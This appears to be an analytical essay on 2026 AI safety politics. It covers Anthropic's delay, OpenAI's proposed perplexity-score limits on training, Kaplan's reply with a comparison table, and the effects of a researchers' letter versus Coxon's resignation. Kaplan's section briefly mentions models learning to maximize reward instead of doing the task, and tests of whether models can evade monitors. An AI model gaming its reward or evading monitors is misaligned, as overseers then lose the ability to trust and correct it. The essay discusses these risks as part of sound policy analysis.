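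A commercial motive fits Anthropic's call for legislation better than it fits the company's delay. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest rival. If a law makes every lab wait equally, Anthropic keeps its lead and loses little. If Anthropic alone waits six weeks, it loses about half its lead. The delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity, unless the company expected investors to reward it for looking careful. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so nobody can say how much the essay contributed.

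### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

In the last two weeks of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of a more technical kind. Pachocki began in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, by suggesting a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually report its logarithm:

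log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*

Here *N* is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower score means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. A score of 0.80 would correspond to 45%.

Pachocki argued that small gains on this scale can bring unforeseen abilities. OpenAI's models became far better at mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, and one began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade, at about 0.76. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants labs to agree on a score that none will pass until monitoring has improved, and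 to use it together with other measurements.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman put the idea more broadly in "People must remain in control of the future". They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and letting developers raise the limits as safeguards improve. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that Pachocki had not named a first limit or a date, and Altman and Brockman did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

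Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December. He welcomed the disclosure but argued that pretraining scores are a poor basis for a speed limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing them. He compared the pretraining scores of several OpenAI models with their results on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
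|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the score, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them to use more reinforcement learning. If they reward a model carelessly, it may learn to maximize the reward instead of doing the task. Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law.

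Pachocki had already conceded part of this. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses he named, including that labs use different test texts and that written reasoning makes models more capable without improving their perplexity score. He had also proposed using perplexity with other measurements, so Kaplan's figures are mainly evidence against using it alone. Kaplan prefers a combination that includes tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, outside auditors inside the labs, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to build its successor. The two men disagree more about how to measure progress than about whether labs should accept limits.

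This exchange passes the test better than anything else in 2026. Pachocki asked rival labs to be open about their pretraining progress, and twelve days later Kaplan published the corresponding curves for Claude and made clear he was replying. No breach or election explains why Anthropic released those particular figures that week. The change is small because publishing a curve doesn't slow anyone down, but labs can't agree on a limit until they can compare their models. Few researchers have Pachocki's advantage of being able to publish their own company's secret figures first.

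### Many mild voices and one stark one

Coxon took part in the July letter, and the letter and his resignation came six weeks apart, against the same background. They show what a mild text signed by many people and a stark statement by one person can each do.

The companies could endorse the letter because it accused nobody and asked only for preparation. Executives then used its language to describe their own plans, which made it easier for rivals to discuss the same thing. Its mildness also let the government respond without doing what the letter asked. By early December Washington had a voluntary accord and a hotline with China, but had not announced an international programme to develop tools for pacing.

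No company endorsed Coxon's claim that neither lab was acting responsibly. His audience was perhaps a hundred thousand times the number of people who signed the letter, and he drew a frank answer from a senior colleague who still worked at Anthropic. But he did not ask for a particular law or training decision, so it is harder to say whether practice moved in the direction he wanted. He also gave up his job and left the industry. Most of the letter's signatories kept their jobs, although OpenAI later dismissed three of them for reasons still in dispute.

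Another researcher who resigned tomorrow should not expect to reach 100 million people. Coxon spoke seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which had given the public a concrete example of what he feared. He was also a pretraining researcher leaving a company known for its caution. Someone with a less timely warning might resign and get only a few thousand readers.

On the available evidence, the letter probably did more than the resignation to give the companies a shared vocabulary, while the resignation did more to make the public listen. The breach explains better than either why executives wanted to slow down at all. Records from inside the labs could change that judgement. For example, if Amodei's first draft dated from August, Coxon could have affected the essay's timing but not the decision to write it.
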